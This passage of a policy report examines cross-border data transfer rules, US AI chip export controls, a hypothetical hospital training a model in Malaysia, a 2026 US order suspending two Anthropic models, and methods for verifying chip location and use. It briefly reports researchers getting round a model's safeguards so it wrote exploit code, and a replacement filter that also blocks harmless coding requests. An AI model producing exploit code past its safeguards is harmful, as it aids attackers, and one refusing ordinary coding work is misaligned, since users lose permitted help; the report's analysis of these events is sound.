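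The scheme has ten members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei), the United States and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data law. A certifier's announcement in MarTech Series lists Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom as associates.

A company applies to an "accountability agent", a private firm or public body that the scheme has approved. The agent compares the company's policies and practices with 50 requirements on topics such as notice, choice, security, and people's access to their own data. The company fixes any gaps, receives its certificate and goes through a review every year. Processors, which handle data on a customer's instructions, have a separate certificate, as Inside Privacy's *Global CBPR and PRP Certifications Launched* explains.

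Few companies have joined the Global CBPR certification scheme. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) reports about 100 certified companies at the launch in June 2025, covering more than 2,000 corporate entities, and 30% growth in the first nine months. That makes roughly 130 companies, compared with more than 3,700 in the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

A certificate is also more useful in some places than in others. The annual report lists only Japan, Singapore, the Dubai centre and Bermuda as recognising it as a legal basis for transfers. American law puts no general limit on sending personal data abroad, so an American exporter rarely needs such a basis.

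### What a certificate saves one company

A hypothetical company in Denver runs a loyalty scheme for hotels in Singapore, Tokyo and Paris. The hotels send the company their guests' names, stays and preferences. The company obtains a Global CBPR certificate.

Hogan Lovells' *The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules* notes that Singapore accepts the certificate for overseas transfers without further compliance steps, so the Singapore hotel can rely on it alone. The Tokyo hotel can rely on it too, with one exception. If a sister hotel in Paris has sent Tokyo a French guest's details under the adequacy decision, Japan's supplementary rules bar Tokyo from using the certificate to pass them on to Denver. The Commission insisted on this because it considered protection under the older Asia-Pacific version of the scheme clearly lower than under Japanese law.

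A Global CBPR certificate has no legal effect for data sent directly from Paris, because EU authorities have not approved Global CBPR as a certification scheme under the GDPR.

| Step | Singapore and Tokyo | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| List the data, write policies, secure the systems | Done once, for the certificate | Reusable, after a check against the GDPR |
| Legal basis for the transfer | The certificate | Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses |
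| Assessment of US surveillance law | Not part of certification | Needed if the company uses the clauses |
| Outside review | Every year, by the accountability agent | Does not count towards GDPR compliance |

The company saves much internal work because it has to map its data and secure its systems only once. It must still complete the legal steps for Europe, the hardest of which is assessing surveillance law.

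### Doubts about enforcement

Companies pay the private certifiers that assess them, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, an American privacy certifier, of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews it had promised. The reviews were for TRUSTe's own privacy seals, but by then it had also become the first accountability agent in the Asia-Pacific scheme.

The scheme's defenders can reply that a public authority in each member country can act against a company that breaks its promises, even if the certifier does not. The FTC has used this power mostly against companies that claimed a certificate they did not hold. Those cases are easy to prove, whereas showing that a company with a real certificate has stopped meeting the requirements takes an investigation.

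The forum has also tightened its requirements, which will number 57 from April 2027 and include new duties on risk assessment, breach notification, and sensitive and children's data. BBB National Programs (2026), itself a certifier, says the changes strengthen accountability. They bring the scheme's written requirements closer to the GDPR but do not change who pays the certifier.

Cross-border enforcement depends on a cooperation network of privacy authorities. The Global CBPR Forum says the network has 29 members, after the authorities of Thailand and South Africa joined. The network helps authorities work together on a case, but each still acts under its own law, so a guest in Singapore whose data leaks in Denver would probably depend on the FTC to punish the company.

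### Matching contract terms

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the EU each published model contract terms for data transfers in 2021, and officials later produced a joint guide comparing them clause by clause. Both sets require the recipient to secure the data and limit its use, so a lawyer who knows one set can find the matching duty in the other.

The guide does not make the ASEAN and EU clauses interchangeable. Companies may adapt the ASEAN clauses and choose whether to include rights for the individuals concerned. Companies using the EU clauses can't make changes that contradict them, and must let individuals enforce many of the terms. They must also check the destination's laws on government access, which the ASEAN clauses don't require. A company that receives data from both Germany and Malaysia can draft faster with the guide, but it must still sign the EU clauses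 for the German data.

### Promises about government access

The OECD's declaration of December 2022 addresses government access to personal data held by companies, which certificates and contracts cannot do. The OECD's 38 members and the EU declared that their police and intelligence agencies follow shared principles when they obtain this data. The principles require a legal basis, a legitimate aim, prior approval under set rules, safeguards for handling the data, transparency, independent oversight and a remedy for people whose rights the agencies violate.

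These principles closely resemble what European regulators examine in an impact assessment. A company could cite the declaration as supporting evidence but would need other evidence too, because the declaration is not binding and creates no body to check whether governments comply. It deals with data that companies hold, so it barely covers interception that an agency carries out by itself. Neither China nor India belongs to the OECD.

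"Data free flow with trust" is even vaguer. Japan's prime minister Shinzo Abe introduced the phrase in 2019, and the G7 adopted it. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a partnership at the OECD for governments and experts to work on practical obstacles to transfers. The phrase's main use has been to keep governments with quite different privacy laws in the same discussion, and it doesn't authorize any company to transfer data.

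### Trade clauses and their exceptions

Trade treaties can require governments to let data cross borders. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Australia, Malaysia and Singapore, requires each party to allow cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, for business purposes. A government may restrict these transfers for a "legitimate public policy objective", provided that the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection and goes no further than the objective requires.

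If a treaty member required hospitals to get a ministry's approval before any patient record left the country, another member could argue before a panel that encryption and a contract would protect patients just as well. If the panel agreed, the approval rule would break the treaty.

The same rule would be almost impossible to challenge under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ASEAN countries. Its data clause makes much the same commitment but exempts any measure that a government itself "considers necessary" for a public policy objective. A footnote confirms that the government applying the measure decides whether it is necessary, and the treaty's dispute procedure does not cover the chapter. China has applied to join the CPTPP, where its security assessments would face the stricter test, although both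 treaties also have a broad exception for essential security.

The EU writes its clauses differently. Its 2020 trade agreement with Britain prohibits a list of specific restrictions, such as requiring companies to store data locally or use local computing facilities. A separate provision lets either side keep any rules on personal data, including rules on transfers, if its law offers ways to transfer data "under conditions of general application".

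| | CPTPP | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Allow business transfers in general | Avoid a list of localisation measures |
| Test for privacy rules | No more restrictive than required | Law must provide generally available means of transfer |
| Could a panel ask whether a milder privacy rule would do? | Yes | Not if that condition is met |

The GDPR easily meets the EU's condition because any exporter can use standard contractual clauses, so a panel would have no reason to ask whether the transfer impact assessment is excessive. Britain joined the CPTPP in December 2024 and is therefore bound by both the EU's condition and the CPTPP's. If it copied a strict new EU transfer rule, the EU would have little ground for complaint, but Japan or Australia could ask Britain to show that no milder rule would work.

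### The World Trade Organization

The broadest e-commerce agreement does not cover cross-border data flows. On 28 March 2026, 66 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which account for about 70% of global trade, adopted interim arrangements for applying it among themselves, according to DFAT (2026), Australia's foreign ministry. The trade journalist Kanth reports that the Biden administration had the provisions on cross-border data flows removed from the draft, and that the United States still did not join.

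The agreement's remaining provisions include a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The ban matters more now that WTO members have failed to renew a general 1998 moratorium on such duties. But a country could join the agreement and still forbid its banks to send customer data abroad.

The agreement is not in force. It needs 45 acceptances, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and participants are aiming for mid-2027 (Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026)). In July, the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning its WTO status, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)).

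### The US agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia

The United States has meanwhile sought data promises from individual countries in exchange for lower tariffs. Two of the resulting agreements, with Malaysia (American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025) and Indonesia (World Trade Institute, *Indonesia*, 2026), contain both data and export control clauses.

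| | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 26 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Data | Ensure business transfers "across trusted borders" | The same, and recognise US data protection as adequate |
| Export controls | Align with all unilateral US controls in force | Align with US controls and help enforce them |
| Takes effect | 60 days after both sides confirm ratification | 90 days after both sides confirm ratification |
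| Notice to withdraw | 180 days | 30 days |
| In force in early December 2026 | No | No |

The data clauses bind only the Asian partner. Neither main text defines a "trusted border", so it is unclear whether a transfer from Malaysia to an American company's servers in a third country would qualify. Neither agreement provides a neutral panel, and a party that considers the other in breach can act under its own law, which for the United States could mean tariffs.

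Indonesia also reversed the usual order by promising an adequacy finding in a tariff negotiation, whereas the Commission studied Japanese law for about two years before approving it. ERIA's *Rethinking Indonesia-US Cross-Border Personal Data Transfer* objects that Indonesia's data protection regime is still incomplete. Indonesia's government reads the commitment narrowly, as covering limited transfers in accordance with national law, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

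On export controls, both countries would have to ensure that their companies do not "backfill" US restrictions by taking orders that American companies must refuse. Both would also cooperate, within their own laws, to restrict dealings with companies on US blacklists. The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry insists the agreement safeguards the country's sovereignty and policy autonomy. That claim is hard to reconcile with a duty to align with "all unilateral export controls" of another state, even if Malaysia would carry out that duty through its own regulatory process.

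Indonesia's duties are more detailed. An annex on the World Trade Institute site would require Indonesia to restrict the export, re-export and in-country transfer of US-controlled items unless the company shows authorisation from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or proves that it needs none. BIS now treats some rentals of computing power as in-country transfers. If Indonesia accepted that reading, its officials would have to stop a Jakarta data centre from renting large numbers of chips to a Chinese developer without a BIS licence. The US government could then answer the objection that it has no authority over a foreign company's services abroad.

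These trade clauses are not yet binding. A day after Indonesia signed its agreement, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreements were meant to reduce. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called his country's agreement "null and void" (The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*). By November, however, he was arguing that total tariffs could not exceed the promised 19%, saying "We were the first to sign" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*). VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* confirms that Malaysia's agreement remained unratified. Neither side had ratified Indonesia's agreement by 26 November, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026).

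The texts still have some influence because Washington has proposed new tariffs and will not settle Malaysia's final rate until early 2027. Malaysia has already pledged to keep blacklisted companies out of its data centres, much as the unratified agreement would require. The benefit to Malaysia is uncertain. Under both agreements, the United States "may" consider cooperation when it administers export controls, but does not have to, and in November BIS imposed its new chip licence requirement on both countries.

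## One AI service under several sets of rules

A hypothetical German hospital group wants to train a model that finds tumours on medical scans. It leases 32 dedicated servers, with 256 American-designed H100 chips, in a Malaysian data centre that a Singapore company owns and runs. The centre will hold 2,000 of these chips. A software firm with a parent company in Shenzhen rents another 600.

### Delivery of the chips

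The server supplier needs an American licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer has no American parent. The Chinese-owned firm adds no further requirement for now, because its 600 chips provide about 9.5 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold, and make up less than half of the centre's capacity.

The hospital group has no part in the licence application, but it gets no computing power if BIS refuses. A licence would not help the group under EU law, because BIS does not assess how the centre protects patients. The licence could save the Singapore company some work under Malaysia's planned disclosure duty, because the application would already list the chips. The duty will cover power use as well as chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

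### Admission of customers

The supplier must obtain the centre's customer checks, so the Singapore company has to ask both tenants who owns and controls them. It must also keep monitoring how much they rent. If the Chinese-owned firm expanded to 800 chips, it would have about 12.7 million TPP, and the Singapore company would need a BIS licence for the change of use. A centre that ignored this requirement could lose its supply of American chips, which would also harm the hospital group, even though it had never seen the other tenant's contract.

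The checks can move personal data across borders. If a family owns the hospital group, the customer file may include the relatives' names, addresses and passport copies. Sending that file from Germany to Singapore is a transfer under the GDPR, and Singapore has no adequacy decision. The file may then go to the American supplier, which must be able to show BIS the results of the checks.

The group needs more than the contract that covers its patients' scans, because the Singapore company handles the scans on the group's instructions but keeps the customer file for its own purposes, and the EU's standard contractual clauses have different terms for each role. The group could reduce the problem by keeping the passports in Germany and sending a signed statement that nobody in a restricted country owns or controls the group. This may be enough, since the text that National Law Review quotes calls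 for "sufficient information" about the checks.

The Chinese-owned firm could face a harder conflict, because Chinese law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Shenzhen parent might therefore refuse to hand over shareholders' details that could reach BIS. The supplier would have to treat an unresolved refusal as a sign of prohibited use, which could delay the delivery that the hospital group is waiting for.

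BIS already collects customers' identities directly under another part of its chip rules. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters that sell certain chips to China under the January 2026 policy must list intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them. Many entries will be company names, which are not usually personal data, but the name of a contact person or sole trader would be.

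### Arrival of the records

The duties shift to the hospital group, which is responsible for sending the scans out of the EU. Malaysia has no adequacy decision, so the group needs standard contractual clauses and a transfer impact assessment. That assessment has to account for a gap in Malaysia's data protection act, which does not bind the federal and state governments.

The group can strengthen its position by replacing patients' names with codes and keeping the key in Germany. The European Data Protection Board accepts this as effective protection if foreign officials could not identify the patients by combining the scans with other information. Software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a detailed head scan, so the group may also have to delete the facial features.

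German social law sets a stricter limit. Since July 2024, it has allowed hospitals to process health data in a cloud service only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in states it treats as equivalent, or in countries with an adequacy decision. The law defines a cloud service as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. The group might argue that its dedicated servers fall outside that definition, but a regulator could disagree and stop the project at this step. The remaining steps assume the argument succeeds.

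The Chinese-owned firm's presence in the building does not make the arrangement a transfer to China. The group still has to check that the firm cannot reach the group's servers or storage. The Singapore company's customer file would help because it identifies the firm, but the company may have to keep the file confidential.

### Remote maintenance

Suppose a training run fails and the Singapore company asks its engineers in India to find out why. If the error log contains readable scans, patient data would become available in another country, as with the Lisbon insurer's claim letters, and the hospital group would have to justify that as well.

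US chip controls focus more on the hardware. When BIS restated its headquarters test in May, it said the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a replacement for a broken chip is a new shipment to Malaysia, and it needs a licence unless it qualifies for one of the few remaining exceptions mentioned in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

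A good access log would be useful under both sets of rules, because it could show a German regulator which engineers viewed the hospital group's files and BIS how much computing power each customer used. The Singapore company would need to separate the two records, since BIS doesn't need to know which engineer opened a scan.

### Export of the trained model

When training ends, the group copies the model to Germany and wants to delete it from the Malaysian servers. The copy does not need an American licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models, but a tumour detector would have been far too small to be covered. BIS removed that control in November 2026, along with a related rule on foreign-made products.

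EU law may still treat the model as personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. The group therefore has to test whether the model can reproduce patients' scans. If it can, any copy left in Malaysia needs the same protection as the scans.

Selling the model could make chip and data rules interact again. Suppose the group agrees to supply it to a chain of clinics in Beijing while the model is still training on the Malaysian servers. Jones Day notes that the November rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. The group's 256 chips provide only about 4.1 million TPP. However, under the disputed reading that adds up the computing power of all restricted companies, the hospital group's chips and the Chinese-owned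 firm's would total about 13.6 million TPP. The Singapore company would then need a licence because of a sale by its German customer.

If the model could reproduce scans, the sale would also transfer patient data to China. A promise in the lease not to supply the model to restricted companies would therefore help the Singapore company comply with American law and help the hospital group avoid a difficult transfer under EU law. Apart from such terms and the shared access log, complying with the two sets of rules takes mostly separate work.

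### Control over territory, operator and chips

The hospital group could avoid much of this by staying in Germany, but moving the servers changes only which country they are in. A government or customer may also want control over the company that operates the servers and over the supply of chips. The main arrangements for reducing conflicts differ in whether they secure control over location, operator or chip supply.

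| Arrangement | Territory | Operator | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European region of an American cloud | European | American parent | Depends on US policy |
| Sovereign cloud with European owners | European | European, often using American software | Depends on US policy |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Unchanged | Sets terms for some police orders | Unchanged |
| Data embassy | Host state gives up some authority | Depends on who runs it | Unchanged |
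| Proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act | More capacity in the EU | Graded for public buyers | Considered in the grading, but still largely foreign |

#### Local regions and sovereign clouds

A "region" is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company sells as a separate location. If the hospital group chose an American company's Frankfurt region and blocked access from outside Europe, it would avoid the transfer to Malaysia and the Malaysian chip licence, but the American parent would still be subject to US law. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval.

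Sovereign clouds are meant to reduce that exposure, but companies use the name for different structures. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, has its own European companies and staff, but Amazon still owns it. S3NS, a French company that Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology under its own management. An American order could therefore reach Amazon's European companies more easily than S3NS. However, S3NS still relies on Google for software. Both services also need American-designed chips for most advanced AI work, so the November rule's customer checks concern them too.

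#### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, confirms that providers under US jurisdiction must obey valid orders for data they control, even when they store it abroad. It also lets the United States make agreements with other countries that allow each side's investigators to send orders directly to the other's companies in serious criminal cases. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU and the United States began negotiating one in 2019.

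An EU agreement could resolve a legal conflict for a hospital with an American cloud provider. The GDPR does not recognise a foreign order for personal data merely because a court or agency issued it, but an international agreement would provide a basis for recognition. The agreement could also limit whose data investigators may seek, as the British agreement does. It would not govern intelligence surveillance or affect chip licences.

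#### Data embassies

Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg treats the premises much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter them or seize the data without Estonia's consent. The copies protect Estonia's records if an attack or invasion disables its systems at home.

A similar treaty between Germany and Malaysia could address the hospital group's concern about Malaysian officials. But the GDPR has no provision that treats a data embassy as EU territory, so its transfer rules might still apply. Estonia did not face that question because Luxembourg is also in the EU. BIS would still treat a chip in the building as being in Malaysia.

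#### The EU's cloud and AI proposals

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, European Commission, 2026). The aim is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is protected from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

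*EU tech sovereignty package and Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes four proposed assurance levels for services, based on control over the service, the supply chain, data handling, infrastructure location and cybersecurity. Public authorities would assess their own risks and choose a service at the right level. A publicly owned hospital group might therefore have to consider who owns the operator as well as where the servers are located.

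The European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on the text. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026) expects American cloud companies to lobby over the definitions and singles out a clause on recognising foreign providers at level three. A generous version of the clause would keep more suppliers available to public buyers but leave more services under foreign ownership. Neither a generous nor a strict version would soon give Europe its own supply of leading AI chips.

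### The June 2026 directive on two AI models

The hospital group trains its own model, but many organisations use one that an American company developed and controls. This adds another form of dependence. Nine days after the Commission made its proposals, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off such a model.

On 9 June, the American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

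The order restricted access by nationality as well as location. A company can block users in a given country fairly easily, but it cannot readily tell whether someone in Chicago is American or Canadian. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm, covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day but kept its other models available.

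The dispute began after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could do the same, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

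#### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption extended to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but not to Fable 5. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

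Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick's statement covers both models, although S&P Global calls the reversal partial. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

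#### The legal basis

Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement covering every foreigner on those grounds. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process required for interim controls. Kessler later said that company-specific letters did not need the interagency review used for licence applications.

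The larger legal question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because users never receive the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program. That is also possible, but it does not make the program controlled source code under the same provision.

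The directive therefore had a weaker basis than the November chip rule has for new shipments, because those shipments move a physical product across a border. An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. In withdrawing it, he did not renounce the power to issue it, and Kessler told Congress in July that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

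### Local chips and data with a foreign model

Amazon Web Services had offered Fable 5 from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. A Swedish customer using the Stockholm region lost the model even though the chips were in Sweden and still worked. Service resumed on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists Ireland and Tokyo among the regions available then, but not Stockholm.

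Using a European region did not keep all the data there either. To use Fable 5 at launch, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and allowed human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that this data had stayed inside AWS with earlier models on the service. Anthropic wanted the records to detect misuse across many requests, but this safeguard raised a data transfer question for European customers. AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to its current documentation, it does not support sharing content with model providers, and in September AWS (2026) announced safeguards that would let eligible customers keep data in a cloud environment they control.

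The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that hosting data and computing power in France could give the country leverage in negotiations but would not prevent such a cut-off. Local facilities still let a customer switch to another model without moving its data. Some European researchers want to build competitive models, while others would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A contract could provide for notice or compensation, but it could not authorise an American company to disobey an export order.

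Open-weight models offer stronger protection because anyone can download and run them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as one fallback but warn that they are less capable. In a July hacking test with 32 steps on a simulated company network, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap could be smaller or larger for other work.

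The German hospital group would have been in a better position than the Swedish customer. Once its model's weights were in Germany, the group could run the model on chips it already owned, and an American order to a developer could not switch it off. If the group had built its tumour detector on a model available only through an American company's service, it would have lost the detector on 12 June, even though its scans and servers were untouched.

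## Checking where chips are and who uses them

To enforce controls on AI chips, officials need to know where a chip is, who is using it and what it is computing. They can check its location fairly well, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number. Finding out who rents it is harder, because companies can conceal their owners. Nobody outside a data centre can yet reliably determine what its chips are computing.

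Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten checks that officials, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate three of the six location checks as highly effective, but none of the four checks on users and uses. The ratings are their judgement and are not backed by tests.

### Records from factory to customer

Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, contract factories make them, and companies such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers. Some data centres buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker. Others buy from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors.

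| Stage | Who holds the record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Serial number and first buyer | Later sales |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Chips installed, buyer and delivery address | Later sales |
| Resale | Distributors and resellers | Next buyer | Sales further down the chain |
| Border crossing | Customs authorities | Declared goods, value and destination | False declarations |
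| Installation | Data centre operator | Servers on site | Often, who uses them |
| Rental | Cloud provider | Account holder, number of chips and hours | The customer's own clients |

No single authority holds all these records. Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible after a resale only if they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is liable too, but BIS usually can't see the reseller's records without help from its government.

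Comparing trading partners' customs records can reveal possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese importers have little reason to hide such servers, because selling them is legal in China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. For example, if a company made servers in Malaysia and sold them through Singapore, China might record Malaysia as their origin while Malaysia recorded Singapore as their destination.

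Searches for individual shipments find far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The method counts only chips named in the documents, so it misses those that smugglers declare as something else.

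### Inspections and registries

An inspector who visits a data centre can compare serial numbers with export records and confirm that the servers work. Testing the servers matters because smugglers can fake serial numbers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, alleging that the scheme used non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. Video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to stage.

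Inspectors also need to know which chips a data centre should have. BIS has records of shipments, but it does not generally require data centres to keep inventory logs. A central registry could list every controlled chip with its owner and location. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would supply much of the information for a registry.

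With a registry, BIS could also ask an owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a data centre should have 2,000 chips but 200 are missing. The chance that a random request for 30 chips includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 20 chips are missing, the chance of detection falls to about 26%, so random requests are good at detecting bulk diversion but can easily miss small thefts. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already remove chips that fail.

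These checks need staff. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, though no such accreditation system exists yet.

### Power and satellite evidence

Electricity supply limits how many chips a building can run. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt supply can run at most 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, at full power. If export records showed 20,000 chips going to that building, most of them could not be running there at full power. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case use similar reasoning, alleging that the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers had no capacity to store or use so many.

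Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, because infrared images show the heat the buildings give off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often this method would raise a false alarm.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers may increasingly be able to split one training run across many small sites.

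### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

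If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China and Hainan, which are about 2,000 kilometres away or more. It does not show which country the chip is in, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore.

The figure assumes that the signal travels only through fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit for any type of link is about 1,500 kilometres. A reply to a server in Singapore would still show that the chip is not in China. Near a border, the method needs much faster replies. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, even if the signal travelled only through fibre.

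A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. Cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delays, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen could answer just as quickly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several servers can narrow the estimate of a chip's location, though these delays still cause errors.

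The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Chips cannot reply while they are still in a crate, so the check misses diversion before installation unless a registry shows that the chips never reported. Even so, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the delay in a chip's reply is harder to fake than its owner's GPS readings or an internet address. The method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

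### Who rents the chips and what they compute

Location checks reveal nothing about who is using a chip remotely. To identify remote users, officials rely largely on the customer checks that the November 2026 rule requires. Screening software can compare a customer's owners and directors with company registers and US blacklists, but it will miss owners who are missing from its data. A customer can also rent from several cloud companies, each of which sees only the computing power it rents out itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers exchange information to detect this.

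Cloud companies know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for them. An auditor can use those records to estimate the total number of operations:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Running 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 30 days performs about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the same number of operations could train a chatbot or rank products for an online shop.

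Ansari cites software that distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy when customers did not try to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who do. Even with honest customers, false alarms could be a problem. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 19 training runs but also 49 other jobs.

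Chips could securely count their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The count would still not show what the operations were for.

| Question | Best available evidence | Main weakness | Confidence |
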